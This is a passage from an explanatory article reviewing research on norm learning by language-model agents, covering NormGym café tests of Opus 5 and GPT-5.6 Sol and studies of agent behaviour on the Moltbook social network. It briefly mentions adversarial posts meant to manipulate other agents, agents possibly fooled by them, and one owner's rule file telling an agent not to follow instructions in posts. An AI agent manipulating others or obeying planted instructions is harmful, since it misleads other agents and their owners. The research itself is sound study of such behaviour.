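The two leading models scored only slightly lower in a new place, which suggests that their successes came from learning a rule and not just a safe route through the café. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. Results also differed widely between families of norms, which the averages don't show. In the familiar café, Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the queueing tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.8 per cent, but on allocation GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48.5 per cent and Opus 5 in 30.3 per cent.

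The human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. Li and colleagues wanted to show that people could solve the tests, and the figure does show that. But it doesn't represent a typical person, so we can't use it to tell whether an average person would beat Opus 5.

A model can also pass these tests when its final belief includes rules that don't exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final belief into separate rules and compared them with the real norm. They found that 43 per cent of Opus 5's rules were invented, and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions, such as those about avoiding collisions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added that agents must keep out of certain areas and leave by a particular route. Following such extra rules may add a few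 steps without lowering the compliance score. It would matter more if the model scolded others for using the wrong route. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own, so the percentages are rough.

### A habit that nobody punishes

In the experiment that bears most directly on telling a norm from a habit, Li and colleagues also gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that was unrelated to the norm and never led to a red cross. These agents all left by the same door when the norm concerned how or when to move, and they all moved one step and then waited one when it concerned access or allocation.

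These habits closely resemble norms from elsewhere in the test. In some of the other communities, everyone has to leave by one particular door, and in another, nobody may move on two turns in a row. An observer who only counted behaviours would see much the same regularity in communities with habits and communities with norms, and would need the red crosses to tell them apart.

In this test on eight norms, GPT-5.6 Sol never named the extra habit as the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. A model that only copied the majority would have no basis for separating the two patterns, so the result is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was doing something better than copying.

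The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues tested only one model and chose these eight norms from those on which it had already scored 100 per cent. The experiment therefore left out cases where a newcomer struggles to find the norm, which is when a distracting habit seems most likely to mislead it.

The model's score fell on two norms that each forbade a particular door. When the bottom door was banned, the model took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the ban. It had treated an unpunished habit, "move one, wait one", as a norm, though it did not describe it in those words. Some of the decline may be chance, because a model that gets every test right on a norm has probably been a little lucky and might do worse on a second attempt even without a distraction. Repeating the same eight norms without the extra habit would have shown how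 much of the decline was due to chance.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and barely improved after that, although they kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. Most of the human participants said they had learned from watching others, or from both watching others and making mistakes themselves.

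In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96, and none of them received a red cross. The model retained this inference until step 96, when it received a sanction for one of its own moves.

A single missing sanction is often weak evidence against a norm, but 173 of them are strong evidence. Even if the model had assigned a probability of only one in ten to a breach being sanctioned, each unpunished move should have multiplied the odds of its supposed norm by 0.9, and all 173 should have divided the odds by about 80 million. Every breach in NormGym draws a sanction, so the first unpunished move was enough to refute the belief.

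The design of the test may explain part of this preference for first-hand experience. When a model breaks the norm, its instructions for that step mention the sanction in words, whereas a sanction on another agent appears only as a red cross in a picture. The model's limited memory then records the sanctions it received but not those other agents received.

That explanation fits the missed sanctions of others better than it fits the 173 moves. There were about three of these moves per step, so nearly every picture gave the model new evidence against its belief. Li and colleagues could separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning by listing everyone's sanctions in the text and rerunning the test.

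### Practice that did not carry over

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise. The model had to pick the right norm from a list, choose a permitted action, judge whether another agent's move would break the norm, or do a mixture of the last two. The final column shows how often it completed an errand in the familiar café without breaking a norm it had not trained on.

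| Exercise | Score on the exercise before training | Score after training | Success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved greatly at each exercise, including with norms it had not seen before, but very little of this carried over to the café. After learning to judge other agents' moves with 80 per cent accuracy, it still did not complete a single errand without a breach. The best result was 7 successes in 51 tests (13.7 per cent). Trained models still hardly changed their beliefs after watching others.

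In the exercises, the model received the history of an episode and a specific question about it, whereas in the café it had to decide which events mattered while also finding its way to the counter. That difference may explain the gap. A larger model might do better, but Li and colleagues trained only this one, which initially could not complete any errand lawfully.

Conventional reinforcement learners also trained for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, they completed nearly every errand in the familiar café but usually broke the norm on the way. With the penalties, they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of tests they only waited. They completed the errand without breaking the norm in only 8 to 13 per cent of tests. The penalties discouraged movement in general but seldom taught the learners which moves to avoid.

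### A café where every breach draws a cross

The models had trouble even though the community's norms were unusually easy to infer. Sanctions in NormGym are certain, public and immediate, and agents receive them only for violating a norm. An ideal observer could therefore rule out any candidate norm that was inconsistent with even one red cross or one unmarked move.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, waiters never shout for their own benefit and passengers never stay silent for fear of a fight. The instructions tell the models what a red cross means, so a newcomer never has to decide whether a raised voice was a reproach or a greeting. The norm stays the same throughout, and the other agents follow scripts, so they can't misunderstand one another or change their minds. Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications, which let them study how agents learn norms separately from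 how they interpret reactions.

The scores are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how well the same models would do among people who object to one breach in ten. The experiment with the extra habit depends even more on perfect sanctions. If most breaches went unpunished, the real norm would look much more like the habit, and the model would have to tell them apart by comparing how often departures from each drew a reaction.

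Every community in NormGym also has exactly one norm, which the model is instructed to infer, so NormGym does not test whether a model can tell if a community has a norm at all. A model that always reports some rule is not penalised, though it would report false norms in a café that had only habits. Adding a few communities with a shared habit but no norm would show whether a model can tell the difference.

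## Looking for norms among language-model agents on Moltbook

In NormGym, the researchers chose each norm and marked every breach with a red cross. Nobody has done this for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Any norms there must come from the agents, their owners or the platform, and an observer has to find them as a newcomer would. Some researchers report that the agents already enforce norms on one another.

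Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. They explain that an agent with the Moltbook add-on fetches a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. The agent reads the feed and may then comment or write a post. Agents can also vote posts and comments up or down. Each post belongs to a community called a submolt, which is supposed to have a topic, such as philosophy.

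### Votes and comments

An agent that upvotes a post on Moltbook may only be following a checklist, rather than showing approval. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored the platform's advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) treats an upvote as an explicit sign that an agent likes something, which would be reasonable on a site for people but may be wrong for upvotes cast after that change.

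A downvote would come closer to expressing disapproval, but agents hardly ever use it. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had received a downvote, about one in 6,200. On Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook resembles, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of all votes.

The attention a post gets is no better a guide. According to *Agents in the Wild*, adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. The agents that replied may have been objecting to the posts or fooled by them.

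That leaves the text of the comments, which can at least state what the commenter objects to.

### Warnings in reply to instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a public archive covering 14,490 agents. They searched each post for words that urge action, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and divided the number of matches by the length of the post. They called a post "action-inducing" if it scored above zero, as 7,173 posts (18.4 per cent) did.

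They then used keywords to sort the comments into endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity and "other". A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most comments fell under "other". Endorsement was more common than norm enforcement, and insults were rare.

Action-inducing posts drew a higher proportion of norm-enforcing replies than other posts. Manik and Wang show the proportions only in charts, and they call the difference significant without naming a statistical test. They conclude that the agents regulate one another selectively and describe this as early evidence of norms emerging without human oversight.

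Their second paper, *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026), uses the same posts and comments but more careful language. "Norm enforcement" becomes "corrective signaling", and the score, now called directive intensity, explicitly does not measure intent or moral content. Corrective replies became more likely as directive intensity rose. Because comments on the same post may resemble one another, Manik and Wang checked this with a model that has the general form

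$\log \dfrac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta\,DI_j + u_j$,

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that comment $i$ on post $j$ is corrective, $DI_j$ is the post's directive intensity, and $u_j$ allows for anything else about the post that makes all its comments more or less corrective. The constant $\alpha$ sets the general level, and $\beta$ measures the effect of directive wording. They found that $\beta$ was still positive.

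The pattern therefore seems real, but neither score measures risk. A bread recipe can contain as many instructions as a guide to switching off a firewall. To show that agents challenge risky instructions in particular, Manik and Wang would have to compare risky instructions with harmless ones. The difference they found could also arise because "don't do this" is a more natural reply to an instruction than to a poem.

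At least 85 per cent of posts in the archive have no recorded reply, because the 5,712 comments could cover only 15 per cent of posts even if each were on a different one. Some replies may be missing, since the archive consists of periodic snapshots.

### Where else a warning could come from

Some of the replies that Manik and Wang counted as norm enforcement may not be objections. For example, "Great guide, but it's risky to run this without a backup" contains one of their keywords but is friendly advice. The person replying wants readers to avoid losing their files and may not think the guide's author did anything wrong.

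Keyword matching can also miss most cases of the behaviour being measured. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how often Reddit users put things right after someone challenged them. Keyword matching detected a direct repair after 2.6 per cent of challenges. When language models judged a sample of 500 challenges, GPT-5.4 found a substantive repair after 47.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 22.2 per cent. The definitions of repair differ somewhat, but a rate that depends this much on the method is hard to interpret by itself.

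Even a genuine warning may come from the model's training rather than from a norm. Developers train language models to warn people about unsafe commands, and a model would probably give much the same warning in a private chat, where there is no community to have a norm. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the same models would warn about the same instructions if Moltbook had no norm. Suppose that 6 per cent of replies to instructions on Moltbook contain a warning, and that the figure would be 5 per cent without a norm. Each warning then multiplies the odds of a norm by only 1.2. If 1 per cent of replies to other posts contain a warning, using that figure as the baseline would wrongly give a factor of six. Researchers could estimate the correct baseline by showing the instructions to the same models outside Moltbook.

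An agent's owner can also make it cautious. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rule file that requires one Moltbook agent to treat all interactions with other agents with caution and not to follow instructions in their posts. If this agent warned others about a suspicious command, it might be applying its owner's rules. It must also avoid provocative posts and, when in doubt, not act, so the rules could also explain its behaviour if it stayed silent.

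### Humans behind the agents

Owners can also tell an agent what to post at a particular moment. Manik and Wang describe their archive as containing no human-generated content, but a security flaw in the site's early days let people post as any agent. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, which Li puts at four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent with at least three posts, Li calculated

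$\text{coefficient of variation} = \dfrac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$.

An agent with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours between posts scores about 0.1. One with gaps of half an hour, 12 hours, half an hour and 3 hours scores about 1.2. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 26.5 per cent scored below 0.5, 36.8 per cent scored above 1 and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

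A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to check the method, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that the owners of irregular agents were paying close attention.

Irregular timing can arise without a human, however. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts at random on a fraction $p$ of those occasions, its score will tend towards $\sqrt{1 - p}$. For an agent that posts one time in four, that is 0.87, which Li would class as ambiguous. The agent would have to post more than three times in four to count as autonomous, so Li's method probably misses many autonomous agents. It can also class an agent as autonomous when it is following a human's instructions, since an agent whose owner has written "warn others about risky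 commands" into its rule file may post at regular intervals.

Li's results mean that a warning on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, unless somebody has checked which agent posted it and how. The results do not show, however, that humans wrote the warnings that Manik and Wang counted.

It also matters how many agents issue the warnings. Cha and Kim (2026) met this problem in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, which examined Moltbook posts from 19 April to 3 May. They studied claims about AI agents as a group, for example that agents have rights or face a threat, rather than norm enforcement. Such claims appeared in 11.9 per cent of posts about law and regulation, compared with 3.0 per cent of ordinary posts. But one author had written 46 per cent of the claims about law, and the difference was no longer significant once Cha and Kim allowed for each author's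 habits. They warn that the activity of a few prolific accounts can be mistaken for a tendency of the whole population.

The same could be true of the warnings. Manik and Wang do not report how many agents wrote them, and the term $u_j$ in their model accounts for similarity among comments under the same post, but not for one agent repeating its warning under fifty posts.

### Looking for enforcement

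Comparing communities is one way to separate a community's norm from the habits of its models. If the same model objected to advertising in the philosophy submolt but not in one for traders, its training alone could not explain the difference. This test is difficult on Moltbook because its communities are barely separate. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* found an author overlap of 33.8 per cent in five of them, compared with 0.5 per cent in matching Reddit communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of submolts contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

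*MoltNet* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. On 9 February, agents flooded the site with 356,389 "protocol posts", which carried machine-readable signatures and made up 96 per cent of that day's posts. *MoltNet* examined 60 submolts that the flood had not reached but where agents discussed it. In 30 of them, at least one agent complained about it, which *MoltNet* takes as a sign that agents enforce norms across communities.

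These complaints are better evidence than Manik and Wang's warnings, because they identify a behaviour and come from submolts it had not overrun. But the agents may have learned to complain about spam from their training data, since such complaints are common in human writing. So many authors are active in several submolts that the complaints from 30 communities may also come from far fewer than 30 independent complainers. The case for a local norm would be stronger if some submolts had consistently welcomed the posts while others objected to them.

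Another test is whether the target of an objection changes its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with five similar ones on Reddit and looked at what happened after one commenter challenged another. The table gives the averages.

| What happened after a challenge | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody replied to it | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| The challenged author came back | 1.2% | 40.9% |
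| The exchange continued for several turns | under 0.1% | 38.5% |

In Moltbook's philosophy community, for example, 171 challenges drew two replies. The challenges included requests for a source and plain disagreement, so many of them did not accuse anyone of breaking a norm. The keywords were less accurate on Moltbook than on Reddit, but after Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, the gap between the two sites remained.

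The agents may not have been ignoring their critics. In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent had to see the criticism itself to respond, and a notification was not enough. They blame the platform's design, since the few agents that came back often dealt with the objection properly. An agent might also change its later posts without returning to the thread, but one finding counts against this. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, researchers at the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence found that the agents never learn from one another.

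Third parties could also support a rebuke, as café customers might back up a waiter. On Moltbook they rarely do so in writing, since fewer than 2 per cent of challenges received a reply from anyone. They could upvote the rebuke instead, but 97.3 per cent of all comments received no upvotes. When several agents do support a rebuke, an observer also has to check who owns them, because they may all belong to one person. Li cites a security investigation that found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed.

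These studies mostly recorded isolated warnings and complaints on Moltbook, with very little sign that anybody backed them up or took notice. Moltbook could still have norms that the studies missed.

### Agreeing on a name

Language models can reach a shared standard when the setting rewards agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had models play a naming game in pairs. Both players chose a name from the same list, gaining points if their names matched and losing points if they did not. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. After many rounds with changing partners, nearly the whole population used the same name.

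This is a convention, like driving on one side of the road. A player that has mostly met partners who choose one name does best to choose it too, regardless of what others think of players who don't. The lost points resemble a sanction, but they come from the rules of the game, and the player that used the popular name loses them too.

The researchers also added players that always chose a different name. If there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched. The majority's treatment of these players before it switched might have revealed disapproval, but players could only choose names. Researchers could test whether the agreement had become a norm by letting players give up some of their own points to penalise a stranger for using the wrong name with somebody else.
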